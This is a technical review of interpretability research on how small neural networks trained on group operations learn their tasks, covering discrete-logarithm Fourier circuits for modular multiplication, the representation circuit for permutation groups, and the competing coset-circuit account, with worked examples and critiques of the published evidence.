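*Grokking Modular Polynomials* gives explicit weights for a two-layer multiplication network that uses every frequency. The paper's solution for addition also uses every frequency, so this is not evidence of a different algorithm for multiplication. Each neuron has a single frequency, and its weights form a wave when the inputs are ordered by discrete logarithm. The weights are those of Gromov's construction for F(f(a) + g(b)), with the discrete logarithm in place of f, g and the inverse of F, and with p − 1 in place of p. As in modular addition, the terms that depend on the phases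 cancel across many neurons, which leaves cos(w(log a + log b − log c)). Averaged over all frequencies, this cosine is 1 for the right answer and close to 0 for every other candidate.

### Sorting the numbers by their logarithms

The same paper also trained networks of 500 neurons on half of the multiplication table modulo 97. It sorted their weights by discrete logarithm and measured how strongly each neuron concentrated on one frequency. The average concentration rose throughout training, and the trained neurons' weights were clearly periodic in the new order.

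Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024) provided independent evidence a month later in *Emergence in non-neural models*. They worked modulo 61 with kernel machines, which predict an answer from an input's similarity to the training examples. A kernel machine does not learn features, so they trained it in rounds. In each round they fitted the machine, computed a matrix of the input directions that most affected its output, and used this matrix to transform the inputs for the next round. Test accuracy stayed near zero for the first several rounds and then jumped to 100%, although the machine fitted its training data perfectly in every round.

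For addition, the final matrix had visible diagonal stripes, with each entry depending only on the difference (or the sum) of its row and column numbers. For multiplication, it had no visible pattern until Mallinar and colleagues reordered the rows and columns by discrete logarithm, which made the stripes appear. They found the same in two-layer neural networks. Striped matrices decompose naturally into sines and cosines, so the stripes indicate a Fourier method, although nobody has fitted a wave to the weights.

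They also generated random striped matrices, put them in logarithmic order for multiplication, and used them to transform the inputs before training. When trained on 17.5% of the table, networks with transformed inputs reached 100% test accuracy within several hundred passes through the data, while networks with ordinary one-hot inputs did not reach it in 3,000. Structure in logarithmic order is therefore enough to make the task easy, though this does not prove that a network depends on such structure when it learns from ordinary inputs.

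### The Discrete-Log Clock

In *The Discrete-Log Clock*, Nguyen (2026) measured one transformer in both bases. The set-up copies the modular-addition experiment of Nanda and colleagues at p = 113, except that the operation is multiplication and the table leaves out zero, which gives 12,544 pairs. The network memorised its 3,763 training pairs within about 500 passes and generalised between passes 9,000 and 14,000.

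With 3 as the generator, Nguyen sorted the embedding's 112 rows by discrete logarithm and applied the usual Fourier transform. The same trained weights gave these results in the two orders:

| Measurement | Ordinary order | Logarithmic order |
|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient of the embedding's spectrum | 0.071 | 0.579 |
| Inverse participation ratio | 52.7 | 4.1 |
| Frequencies more than five times the median size | 0 | 4 |
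| Neurons with over 85% of their energy at one frequency | 0 of 512 | 496 of 512 |
| Average share of a neuron's energy at its main frequency | 5.4% | 92.5% |

The Gini coefficient is 0 if all frequencies are equally strong and approaches 1 if a single one dominates. The inverse participation ratio here is roughly the number of frequencies in use, out of 56. The four strong frequencies were 2, 8, 47 and 56.

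The neurons fall into clusters, one for each of these frequencies. Nguyen plotted a neuron's activity over all pairs of inputs, with both inputs in logarithmic order, and saw diagonal stripes, as expected if the activity depends on log a + log b. The main directions of the embedding also formed smooth waves in this order, and the embedding effectively used only about ten dimensions.

Nguyen concludes that the dense spectrum is an artefact of the basis. The comparison supports this well, since the two columns differ only in the order of the numbers. But Nguyen is wrong to say that *Grokking Modular Polynomials* used the additive transform and missed the structure. Both that paper and Mallinar and colleagues had used logarithmic order two years earlier. Nguyen adds the sparse spectrum in a ReLU transformer and the direct comparison.

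All these networks share logarithmic order, but whether they rely on only a few dominant frequencies may depend on the set-up. Mallinar and colleagues report that their learned features are not low-rank, which implies that their networks used many frequencies even in logarithmic order. They used squaring neurons, no attention and a squared-error loss.

### Why one multiplicative wave looks dense

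Nguyen attributes the density to the logarithm scrambling the numbers. The exact reason is a standard number-theory result about Gauss sums. None of the papers discussed here derives the measured spectra from this result, but the derivation is short.

Write a multiplicative character as χ(a) = e^(iw·log a), with w = 2πk/(p − 1) and k not a multiple of p − 1. Its real part is the cosine wave and its imaginary part the sine wave. Set χ(0) = 0. The coefficient of χ at additive frequency j is the Gauss sum

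G(j) = Σ χ(a)·e^(−2πija/p), summed over a = 1, …, p − 1

For nonzero j, let m = ja modulo p. As a runs through the nonzero numbers, so does m, in a different order. Because χ turns products into products, χ(m) = χ(j)·χ(a), so χ(a) = χ(m)/χ(j). Substituting this gives

G(j) = G(1)/χ(j)

The number χ(j) lies on the unit circle, so dividing G(1) by it rotates G(1) without changing its size. The coefficients at all nonzero frequencies therefore have the same size. The squared sizes of all p coefficients add up to p(p − 1), and the coefficient at j = 0 is zero, so each of the other p − 1 coefficients has size √p.

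A network's weights are real numbers, so it has to store the cosine and sine waves separately, and each wave alone has an uneven spectrum. For p = 7 and k = 2, the cosine wave takes the values 1, −0.5, −0.5, −0.5, −0.5, 1 on the numbers 1 to 6. The sine wave takes the values 0, −0.87, 0.87, 0.87, −0.87, 0. Their coefficients are as follows.

| Additive frequency j | Coefficient of the cosine wave | Coefficient of the sine wave | Joint size |
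|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.37 | −1.18 | 2.65 |
| 2 | −0.17 | 2.64 | 2.65 |
| 3 | −2.20 | −1.47 | 2.65 |

The joint size, the square root of the sum of the two squares, is √7 in every row. Furuta and colleagues plotted a joint size of this kind, taken over all dimensions of the embedding. It is exactly flat if the embedding holds the two waves at equal strength in perpendicular directions, in other words if it places the numbers on a circle. (Nguyen's additive waves repeat after 112 numbers instead of 113, so for that spectrum the result is only approximate.)

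An embedding with one multiplicative frequency therefore has the same flat additive spectrum as an embedding with all of them, and an embedding with random entries has roughly the same spectrum too. The density that Furuta and colleagues measured is real, but it can't be used to tell how many frequencies the network uses. Likewise, an addition network would look dense if it were measured in logarithmic order.

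The cosine bias has a similar explanation. The number p − 1, which acts as −1, has the logarithm (p − 1)/2, so χ(−1) = e^(iπk), which is 1 for even k and −1 for odd k. When k is even, a wave takes the same value on a and p − a, as both waves in the example do. An ordinary sine takes opposite values on these two inputs, so their contributions to its coefficient cancel. Characters with even k therefore produce only cosines in the additive basis, and those with odd k produce only sines.

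If the networks of Furuta and colleagues use multiplicative characters, the bias suggests that the characters with even k dominate. In Nguyen's network, three of the four strong frequencies are even. This could be chance, or it may be related to McCracken and colleagues' finding that networks trained on addition modulo 66 tended to use frequencies that share a factor with the modulus. The embedding of zero could also produce the bias. It affects a single symbol, and a spike at position 0 contributes equally to the cosines at all frequencies and nothing to the sines. Removing the row for zero before the Fourier transform would show whether the bias comes from zero or from the even characters.

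### Causal tests, zero and other limits

Nguyen reports no ablations or other interventions. The measurements describe the weights and activations but do not show that the network's answers depend on the waves. Nanda and colleagues had deleted frequencies from the logits and found that the loss rose. Nguyen also does not report how much of the variation in the logits the proposed formula explains.

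Of the four frequencies, 2, 8 and 56 are even, so their waves have the same value at c and 113 − c. Only frequency 47 separates the two. If the description of the circuit is complete, deleting frequency 47 should leave the right answer tied with its negative on every pair, and accuracy should fall to about half. Deleting frequency 2 should not produce these ties.

The word "clock" in the title also goes beyond the evidence. Stripes in log a + log b and logits that peak at the right answer also fit the pizza algorithm, and Nguyen does not apply the metrics that Zhong and colleagues proposed to distinguish the two algorithms. The paper lists the possibility of other algorithms as a limitation.

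Zero needs separate treatment, and the papers handle it differently. Nguyen excludes it, so the result covers only the part of the table that is a group. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* adds a neuron that responds only to the symbol 0 and raises only the logit of the answer 0. Mallinar and colleagues leave the rows and columns for zero, which contain only zeros, in place when they reorder the rest of their matrices. It is still an open question how a ReLU transformer trained on the full table combines this special case with the logarithmic waves, although only 193 of the 9,409 pairs modulo 97 contain zero.

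In follow-up runs, Nguyen found sparse spectra with four to seven strong frequencies for ten primes between 59 and 113. At p = 113, about 80% of random seeds showed the mechanism. Nguyen calls this universal, but the paper describes the follow-up runs in only two sentences and does not say what the other networks learned or whether they generalised.

### Subtraction has the right basis and a different readout

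The additive Fourier basis is the right one for subtraction, with no logarithm needed, because replacing b with −b only flips the sign of the sines for b. Furuta and colleagues found a sparse embedding like that of addition, but the neuron-to-logit matrix, which reads out the answer, had stronger cosine components than sine components.

They split the logits into the key frequencies, the other frequencies and a residual that no frequency accounts for. Then they computed the loss with some of these parts removed.

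| Parts of the logits kept | Loss for a + b | Loss for a − b |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Key frequencies only | 5.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.71 |
| All frequencies, no residual | 5.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.56 |
| Key frequencies and residual | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Everything except key frequencies | 5.4 | 21.9 |

Both networks fail without their key frequencies. These frequencies are sufficient for the addition network, and removing the rest slightly improves its performance. The subtraction network also needs the residual.

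The loss of 0.71 is close to ln 2 (about 0.69), the loss when two answers tie for the top score on every pair. A readout made only of cosines would produce such ties, because cos(wc) is the same for c and −c, so a − b and b − a would get the same score. The residual would then contain the information that breaks the tie. This explanation fits the lopsided matrix, but Furuta and colleagues did not test it.

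Subtraction does not require the asymmetry. As with 2a + b, giving the two inputs separate embeddings would make training on subtraction equivalent to training on addition, so the asymmetry most likely comes from the shared embedding. A network can therefore learn a circuit that differs from addition's on an operation that only relabels addition's inputs, even when the researcher measures in the right basis.

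### Modular exponentiation

For a prime modulus p, the logarithm of a^b is b·log a modulo p − 1, so taking logarithms turns exponentiation into multiplication modulo p − 1. When p is above 3, p − 1 is not prime, and a second logarithm cannot turn the whole table into addition. For example, the cubes of 1 to 6 modulo 7 are 1, 1, 6, 1, 6 and 6, but a column of a group table never contains repeats.

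In *Learning Modular Exponentiation with Transformers*, Africa, Kapoor and Sorg (2025) studied a harder version in which the modulus c is also an input. Their transformer, with a four-layer encoder and decoder, had to compute a^b modulo c for c up to 100 and for a and b up to a million. It received each number as base-1000 digits.

The choice of training examples mattered most. When Africa and colleagues drew a and b uniformly, test accuracy was 13%. Balancing the answers raised it to 28%. When they drew a and b log-uniformly, so that small numbers appeared much more often, accuracy reached 80%, and also balancing the answers did not improve it further.

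The network learned the moduli in groups. Between passes 1,725 and 1,750, accuracy for the moduli 23, 46, 69 and 92 rose from about 20% to 100%. Multiples of 31, 39 and 47 showed similar jumps. This suggests that the network reuses something across related moduli. For instance, the remainder modulo 46 follows from the remainders modulo 23 and modulo 2, so a network that has solved 23 needs to learn little more to solve 46. But several internal mechanisms could produce these jumps in accuracy.

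The search inside the network found much less. Africa and colleagues projected the embeddings of the numbers 1 to 100 onto their two or three main directions and coloured them by parity, smallest prime factor, multiplicative order and other properties. They saw no clear clusters after the jump, only a general movement towards the centre. This is weak evidence against a Fourier circuit, because they did not look for waves in logarithmic order, which is different for each prime modulus. The network handles many moduli, so two or three directions could easily miss all of these waves.

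In their causal experiment, Africa and colleagues used activation patching, which replaces part of a network's activity with activity from a different input and measures how much the output changes. They patched the decoder's attention heads and found that the heads of the last layer, a quarter of the total, were enough to match the full model's accuracy. But, as they state in the abstract of the conference version, this result covers only inputs where c is greater than a^b, so there is nothing to reduce and the task is ordinary exponentiation with answers below 100. The experiment shows where this computation happens, but it does not identify the algorithm or test modular reduction.

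A fixed prime modulus would make a search for logarithmic waves much easier. Nguyen reports a preliminary result with such a modulus, in which a two-layer transformer computes a^b modulo 41 with 100% accuracy. Nguyen has not yet worked out the transformer's mechanism.

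## Non-commutative groups and the circuit of matrix representations

Relabelling cannot turn the composition of permutations into modular addition, because modular addition is commutative and relabelling preserves commutativity. Reordering the sines and cosines, which worked for multiplication modulo a prime, therefore cannot work here. For non-commutative groups, Chughtai and colleagues proposed the representation circuit, in which larger matrices replace the rotations. They looked for it first in one network trained on S_5 and then in 56 networks trained on seven groups.

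### From angles to matrices

The circuit works for any finite group and any irrep ρ that gives every element its own matrix. It has three steps:

1. Embedding: the network converts the inputs a and b into the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. Multiplication: the neurons compute ρ(a)ρ(b), which equals ρ(ab).
3. Readout: for each candidate answer c, the network computes the trace of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹), which is the character of abc⁻¹.

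The right answer scores highest because characters have an upper limit, which the right answer reaches. Multiplying a group element by itself enough times gives the identity, so some power of ρ(g) is the identity matrix I. Every eigenvalue of ρ(g) is therefore a complex number of size 1. The trace is the sum of the eigenvalues, so for a d × d matrix it is at most d, and it equals d only if all eigenvalues are 1, which means ρ(g) = I. When c = ab, the element abc⁻¹ is the identity, so the score is d.

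A wrong answer can tie with the right one if ρ maps both to the same matrix. A faithful irrep, which maps every element to a different matrix, has no such ties. The sign irrep of a permutation group is not faithful. It maps permutations made of an even number of swaps to 1 and the others to −1, so on its own it leaves half of all candidates tied for first place.

The readout needs no further multiplication of activations. One can always choose the matrices so that ρ(c⁻¹) is the transpose of ρ(c). The trace of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹) is then the sum of the products of matching entries in ρ(ab) and ρ(c). The output weights for c can store the entries of ρ(c), just as they store cos(wc) and sin(wc) in the Fourier circuit.

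For a cyclic group, where the matrices are plane rotations, these three steps are the Fourier circuit.

### A worked example with three objects

The group S_3 consists of the six ways to rearrange three objects. If the objects are the corners of an equilateral triangle, each rearrangement is a rotation or a reflection of the triangle, and the corresponding 2 × 2 matrices form a faithful irrep.

Let a be the cycle that sends 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1, and let b swap 2 and 3. The product ab means b first and then a, as with matrices. It swaps 1 and 2. With each matrix written row by row, the circuit computes

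ρ(a) = (−0.5, −0.87; 0.87, −0.5)

ρ(b) = (1, 0; 0, −1)

ρ(a)ρ(b) = (−0.5, 0.87; 0.87, 0.5)

It then multiplies the entries of this product by the matching entries of each candidate's matrix and adds up the results.

| Candidate c | ρ(c) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Swap 1 and 2 | (−0.5, 0.87; 0.87, 0.5) | 2 |
| Leave everything in place | (1, 0; 0, 1) | 0 |
| Cycle 1 → 2 → 3 → 1 | (−0.5, −0.87; 0.87, −0.5) | 0 |
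| Cycle 1 → 3 → 2 → 1 | (−0.5, 0.87; −0.87, −0.5) | 0 |
| Swap 2 and 3 | (1, 0; 0, −1) | −1 |
| Swap 1 and 3 | (−0.5, −0.87; −0.87, 0.5) | −1 |

The right answer scores 2, three wrong answers score 0, and two score −1. Reversing the order gives ρ(b)ρ(a), the matrix for swapping 1 and 3. This is also the correct result for ba, which is a different permutation from ab.

For this irrep, the score of c equals the number of objects that ab and c send to the same place, minus 1. The right answer agrees with ab on all three objects, so it scores 2. The permutation that leaves everything in place agrees with ab only on object 3, so it scores 0.

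### The network trained on S_5

Chughtai and colleagues' main network has no attention. Each input has its own embedding of 256 numbers, and both embeddings feed into one layer of 128 ReLU neurons without biases. An output layer, the unembedding, turns the neurons' activity into 120 logits. The researchers trained the network for 250,000 passes with weight decay.

S_5 has six irreps besides the trivial one: the sign irrep, two of dimension four, two of dimension five and one of dimension six. One of the four-dimensional irreps, called the standard irrep, comes from the 5 × 5 matrices that permute five coordinates. Those matrices leave the vector (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) unchanged, and removing that direction leaves four dimensions. The two-dimensional irrep of S_3 arises in the same way, so the shortcut for the scores also works here.

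To find out which irreps the network used, Chughtai and colleagues compared its logits for all pairs of inputs with the characters of abc⁻¹. Their measure, logit similarity, is 1 if the logits are proportional to a character and 0 if they are unrelated to it. It was 0.767 for the standard irrep, 0.509 for the sign irrep and 0 for the others. Together, the standard and sign characters explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits.

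The sign irrep can't solve the task alone, but it helps the standard irrep. With the standard irrep alone, the right answer scores 4, and the ten candidates that differ from it by one swap score 2. All ten have the wrong sign. The two similarities imply that the network weights the sign about 0.66 times as heavily as the standard character. With those weights, the right answer scores 4.66 and the highest-scoring wrong answers score 1.66, so the gap grows from 2 to 3.

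The same two irreps dominated the weights. The standard irrep assigns a 4×4 matrix to each of the 120 group elements, so each of the sixteen matrix entries gives a list of 120 numbers, one per group element. These lists span a 16-dimensional subspace, and the sign irrep adds one more dimension. These 17 dimensions contained practically all of both embeddings and 94% of the unembedding, compared with about 14% for random weights.

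The neurons separated just as cleanly by irrep. Of the 128 neurons, 119 used only the standard irrep, seven used only the sign irrep, and two were always off. In a suitable basis, the weights from the standard neurons to the logits also formed the sparse pattern needed to compute a trace. This is good evidence for the readout, since a 16 × 16 table of weights could have had many other patterns.

Then the researchers removed or replaced parts of the network. Guessing uniformly among 120 answers gives a loss of 4.79.

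| Intervention | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.38 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Remove the standard irrep's product ρ(ab) from the neurons | 7.55 |
| Remove the sign irrep's product from the neurons | 0.0009 |
| Remove the standard character from the logits | 7.23 |
| Remove the sign character from the logits | 0.0006 |
| Remove both characters from the logits | 7.60 |
| Replace the neurons' activity with the exact entries of ρ(ab) | 7.00 × 10⁻⁷ |

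The removals are strong evidence that the network's answers depend on these two irreps, especially the standard one. They are weaker evidence about how the network computes the product, because any method that passes information about ab through the standard irrep would fail in the same way without it.

The replacement is even weaker evidence about the multiplication, because Chughtai and colleagues supplied the exact product. The fall in loss confirms that the output layer can use ρ(ab), but not that the neurons obtain it by multiplying matrices. They also recovered the 4 × 4 matrices ρ(ab) from the neurons' activity by a change of basis, with a mean squared error below 10⁻⁸. Such a change of basis exists whenever the activity contains sixteen independent combinations of the matrix entries, so the low error is weaker evidence than it appears.

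### How ReLU neurons could multiply

Multiplication is easiest to follow for the sign irrep, whose matrices are single numbers. Let s be the sign of a and t the sign of b. Four ReLU neurons are enough:

ReLU(s + t) + ReLU(−s − t) − ReLU(s − t) − ReLU(t − s) = 2st

For any pair of inputs, exactly one of the four neurons is active, with the value 2. The formula adds this neuron's value if the signs agree and subtracts it if they differ. The multiplication is exact because s and t can only be 1 or −1. The S_5 network used this method, with some duplication among its seven sign neurons. (The formula printed in the appendix of *A Toy Model of Universality* has only plus signs, which would give 2 for every pair, but the output weights described there supply the minus signs.) In networks whose output layer has a bias, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding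 of Group-Operation Networks*, found a version that needs only two neurons.

Multiplying larger matrices requires many products of numbers. Chughtai and colleagues give a similar ReLU formula for entries that are 0, 1 or −1, but it needs neurons with a bias. The S_5 network has no biases, and its embeddings contain no constant part that could replace them, so it cannot have used that formula as it stands. They also point out that neurons that square their input can multiply any two numbers, because

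xy = ¼((x + y)² − (x − y)²)

A theoretical result from 2026 shows how squaring neurons could organise these products. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, studied two-layer networks with squaring neurons, trained on the complete table of an arbitrary finite group. In their idealised model of training, each neuron almost surely settles on a single irrep (together with its complex conjugate, if it has one), and on only a small part of that irrep's matrices. For an irrep with real matrices, three vectors p, q and r describe the neuron:

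- its weight for the first input a is p·ρ(a)q
- its weight for the second input b is q·ρ(b)r
- its output weight for candidate c is p·ρ(c)r

The square of the sum of the two input weights contains twice their product, (p·ρ(a)q)(q·ρ(b)r). Over neurons that share p and r and whose vectors q form an orthonormal basis, these products sum to p·ρ(a)ρ(b)r, which is one entry of ρ(ab) in a suitable basis. Summing over different p and r as well, with each term weighted by p·ρ(c)r, gives the trace. The squared terms cancel if every neuron is paired with one that has −r in place of r.

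This scheme splits each matrix product across many neurons. A 4 × 4 irrep requires 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 products of matrix entries, and so 128 squaring neurons, two for each product. With ReLU neurons, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) add up to |x|, which grows in both directions from zero, as x² does, and so contains some of the same product. He et al. note that earlier work on modular addition found the same features with ReLU and with squaring, and that the quadratic part of the activation was essential.

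This explains how a network could multiply matrices, but nobody has shown that the S_5 network combines its 119 standard neurons in this way. Chughtai and colleagues expected the network to use some efficient scheme, perhaps like Strassen's algorithm, which needs fewer multiplications because it combines matrix entries first, but they did not identify one.

### The small share of the product

If the standard neurons multiply matrices, ρ(ab) should be visible in their activity. It is, but only as a small part:

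| Neurons | ρ(a) | ρ(b) | ρ(ab) | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.0% |
| Standard | 39.6% | 37.1% | 11.3% | 12.1% |

Most of the variance of the standard neurons comes from parts that depend on only one input. Chughtai and colleagues argue that a single ReLU can multiply only approximately and leaves the other terms as by-products. In their ablations, removing the parts for ρ(a) and ρ(b), or the unexplained 12% of the variance, did not increase the loss.

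The sign neurons partly support this reply. For values of 1 and −1, ReLU(s + t) equals ½(1 + s + t + st), so the product accounts for only a third of the variance even where the multiplication is exact. A share of 11.3% should be compared with that third, not with 100%. But a small product term would also appear in neurons that use the irrep in some other way, as long as their response depends on a and b together, so the table is compatible with matrix multiplication but cannot establish it.

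### Seven groups and two architectures

Chughtai and colleagues repeated the analysis on two cyclic groups (C_113 and C_118), two dihedral groups (D_59 and D_61), S_5, S_6 and A_5. For each group they trained four networks without attention and four transformers, using different random seeds. They concluded that all these networks implement the representation circuit.

The share of logit variance explained by the characters varies more between groups than the other measurements. In the table below, the column for this share gives the range over all eight networks for each group. The product-term column gives the average for networks without attention, then the average for transformers. The losses are averages for the networks without attention.

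| Group | Logit variance explained | Neuron variance from ρ(ab) | Test loss | Loss with only ρ(ab) kept in the neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C_113 | 93–98% | 12%, 17% | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.9 × 10⁻³ |
| C_118 | 97–99% | 13%, 17% | 5.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.6 × 10⁻³ |
| D_59 | 46–68% | 12%, 11% | 6.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ |
| D_61 | 41–59% | 12%, 11% | 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ |
| S_5 | 39–85% | 12%, 10% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
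| S_6 | 35–66% | 9%, 9% | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.7 × 10⁻⁶ |
| A_5 | 25–63% | 10%, 8% | 1.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.3 × 10⁻⁷ |

The main S_5 network was not typical. Its 84.8% is the highest value for any non-commutative group, and the next highest is 73.5%. In many of the other networks, the characters leave about half of the variance unexplained. (The lowest value, 25%, comes from a transformer that had not fully solved the task and still had a test loss of 0.195.)

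The gap between cyclic and other groups also appears between C_118 and D_59, whose tables are the same size. Chughtai and colleagues again attribute it to the ReLU, whose by-products overlap with ρ(ab), so the output layer cannot separate them completely and some reach the logits. They suspect that the sines and cosines of cyclic groups have special orthogonality properties that prevent this, but did not test the idea.

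A simpler explanation is possible. In a cyclic group, any function of a + b − c that takes the same value on x and −x is a sum of characters. If the ReLU distorts the logits but they still depend only on the distance between c and the right answer, the distortion adds frequencies that count as explained. The published lists of frequencies fit this account. In one C_118 network without attention, six of the twelve frequencies are doubles of the other six, if k and 118 − k count as the same frequency. But in S_5 the characters span only seven of the 120 dimensions of the space of functions of abc⁻¹, so most distortions would count as unexplained. The high figures for cyclic groups are therefore weaker evidence for the circuit than they seem, and the low figures elsewhere count less against it. The forum post *How a network learns a finite group* adds that the irreps of a cyclic group are single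 complex numbers, so a fit to the character in such a group can't show whether a network uses anything beyond the trace.

The losses also suggest that the unexplained half of the logits is unnecessary. When the researchers kept only the parts of the neurons' activity that correspond to ρ(ab) in the irreps the network used, the average loss fell for every non-commutative group in the networks without attention. When they removed those parts instead, the average loss on the training data rose to between 6 and 12. On cyclic groups, however, keeping only ρ(ab) raised the loss several hundredfold, to between 0.004 and 0.007. These losses are still small, but the paper's summary of the results states that keeping only ρ(ab) does not affect performance.

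A lower loss after this restriction is also easier to achieve than it seems. Projecting a neuron's activity onto functions of ab averages it over all pairs of inputs with the same product. This removes noise by using the true operation table, which the network itself has no access to. The test therefore shows that the neurons carry enough information about ab in those irreps to give the right answer, but not how the network computed that information.

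The embeddings look much more uniform across groups. In the networks without attention, the irreps that a network used explained at least 98% of each embedding's variance. This means less the more irreps a network used. The result is striking for the main S_5 network, where the irreps fill only 17 of 120 dimensions. But one A_5 network used all four non-trivial irreps, which fill 59 of 60 dimensions and would explain about 98% of the variance of random weights too.

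### Causal evidence for the embeddings

*Grokking as a Subspace Search* (Jeong, Kim and Hwang, 2026) tests the embedding step more directly by confining both embeddings to the 16 dimensions of one faithful four-dimensional irrep of S_5. In networks without attention, trained on 40% of the S_5 table, this reduced the median time to reach 95% test accuracy from 64,050 steps to 150. Networks confined to a random subspace of the same size could not fit their training data, and those confined to half of an irrep's subspace never generalised. The delay before generalisation also disappeared on twelve groups with up to 720 elements, and in transformers.

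This is strong evidence that a complete faithful irrep is a sufficient and unusually good embedding for the task. Networks that trained freely also moved towards it. By the end of training, a median of 90.5% of the embedding's squared size lay in those 16 dimensions, compared with 13.3% at random initialisation. Eight of the twenty networks ended with only 33% to 58% there, but still generalised fully.

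Jeong and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, giving networks embeddings with no faithful irrep. These networks got only 149 of 8,640 test pairs right. They would have failed with any circuit, because such embeddings give different permutations the same vector and no later layer can tell them apart.

None of these interventions tests what the neurons do with the embedded matrices, so the evidence for the multiplication step is still the small ρ(ab) term and the ablations. Stander, Yu and colleagues (*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, 2023) trained the same architecture on S_5 and S_6 and found no evidence of matrix multiplication except for the sign irrep. They attribute the character-like logits to neurons that detect cosets.

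## The coset explanation of the same networks

Stander and colleagues repeated the S_5 experiments of Chughtai and colleagues and added more networks for S_5 and S_6. They reproduced almost all the earlier measurements but interpreted the neurons differently. In their coset-circuit account, each neuron helps check whether the product ab lies in a particular coset, and the output layer then picks the one element consistent with all these checks.

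In a non-commutative group, multiplying a subgroup H by an element g on the left or on the right can give different sets. The left coset gH contains the products gh for every h in H, and the right coset Hg contains the products hg.

### The sign neuron, case by case

The simplest version uses A_5, the subgroup of even permutations. Its two cosets are A_5 itself and the set of odd permutations. A typical sign neuron receives −x from the left input if a is even and +x if a is odd. It receives +x from the right input if b is even and −x if b is odd.

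| a | b | ab | Sum of the two inputs | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | Even | Even | 0 | 0 |
| Odd | Odd | Even | 0 | 0 |
| Odd | Even | Odd | 2x | 2x |
| Even | Odd | Odd | −2x | 0 |

This neuron is active only when ab is odd. When it is inactive, ab may be even or odd, because ReLU also turns the −2x in the last row into zero. A second neuron with all signs reversed is active in exactly that row, so the two neurons together distinguish odd products from even ones.

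These are the same neurons that multiply signs in the representation circuit. Stander and colleagues accept that the network multiplies here, since a sign is a single number, but they dispute it for all the other neurons.

### A neuron for two conjugate subgroups

A_5 is a normal subgroup of S_5, so its left and right cosets coincide. The product of any two of its cosets is therefore a single coset, so the cosets of a and b determine the coset of ab. The only other normal subgroups of S_5 are the trivial subgroup and S_5 itself, and the network needs a less direct method for subgroups that are not normal.

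Let H_1 be the 24 permutations that leave object 1 in place, and H_5 the 24 that leave object 5 in place. These subgroups are conjugate because swapping the labels 1 and 5 turns each into the other. Each right coset of H_1 contains the permutations that send a particular object to 1, and each left coset of H_5 contains those that send 5 to a particular object. The permutations that send 5 to 1 form a coset of both kinds, called the shared coset.

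As before, ab means b first and then a. So ab sends 5 to 1 exactly when b sends 5 to some number k and a sends k to 1. The neuron can check this by using subtraction to compare two numbers. It stores a value v for each of the numbers 1 to 5, adds the value for the number that a sends to 1, and subtracts the value for the number that b sends 5 to.

Suppose the five values are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. The sums before ReLU are then:

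| Number that a sends to 1 | b sends 5 to 1 | b sends 5 to 2 | b sends 5 to 3 | b sends 5 to 4 | b sends 5 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −3 | −4 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −3 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

If b sends 5 to 4 and a sends 4 to 1, the neuron computes 1 − 1 = 0, and ab sends 5 to 1. With the same b, if a sends 5 to 1 instead, the sum is 2 − 1 = 1 and the neuron is active. If a sends 2 to 1, the sum is −1 − 1 = −2, so ReLU outputs 0 even though ab does not send 5 to 1.

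The two values cancel only on the diagonal, where the product is in the shared coset. Each cell covers 576 of the 14,400 pairs, so this neuron is active for 40% of all pairs. When it is active, the product is not in the coset, but when it is inactive, the product is in the coset only a third of the time. A second neuron with reversed values is active in the ten cells above the diagonal, so if both neurons are inactive, the product must be in the coset. Stander and colleagues found between one and fifteen neurons for each such coset in S_5, with a median of around four.

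Off the diagonal, ab could be any of the 96 permutations that do not send 5 to 1, so one shared coset is not enough for the network to determine ab.

The same method works for other subgroups H, provided that multiplying any element outside H by members of H on both sides can produce every element outside H. One such subgroup of S_5 is the Frobenius group F_20. If the objects are numbered 0 to 4, it consists of the 20 permutations that send x to ux + v modulo 5, with u not zero. After many dead ends, Stander and colleagues noticed a neuron whose activity was almost constant on each coset of F_20, which led them to the whole mechanism.

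### How 25 memberships identify a permutation

With five objects and five places, there are 25 questions of the form "does ab send object j to place i?", and each corresponds to one shared coset of 24 permutations. Suppose ab reverses the order of the five objects, sending 1 to 5, 2 to 4, 3 to 3, 4 to 2 and 5 to 1. The groups of neurons for these five cosets are inactive and the other 20 groups are active, so the five inactive groups together identify the permutation. For object 3, for example, the groups for places 1, 2, 4 and 5 are active, so object 3 must go to place 3.

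The output layer can turn this into logits with fixed weights. An active group lowers the logits of the candidates in its coset relative to the rest. If each active group subtracts exactly 1, a candidate loses one point for every object it sends to the wrong place, so the right answer scores 0. Two different permutations disagree on at least two objects, so the best wrong answers score −2.

The activity of real neurons varies in size, as in the table above. The right answer still wins, because it lies only in cosets whose neurons are inactive, while every wrong answer lies in at least two cosets whose neurons are active. This requires enough neurons per coset to cover the negative sums.

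In general, k conjugate subgroups have k² shared cosets. F_20 has six conjugates, counting itself, so there are 36 shared cosets that a permutation of five objects could belong to.

### Coset concentration

To test whether the other neurons follow this pattern, Stander and colleagues defined a measure of how nearly constant a function f on the group is within the cosets of H:

C_H(f) = ( Σ Var[f on gH] ) / Var[f], summed over all cosets gH

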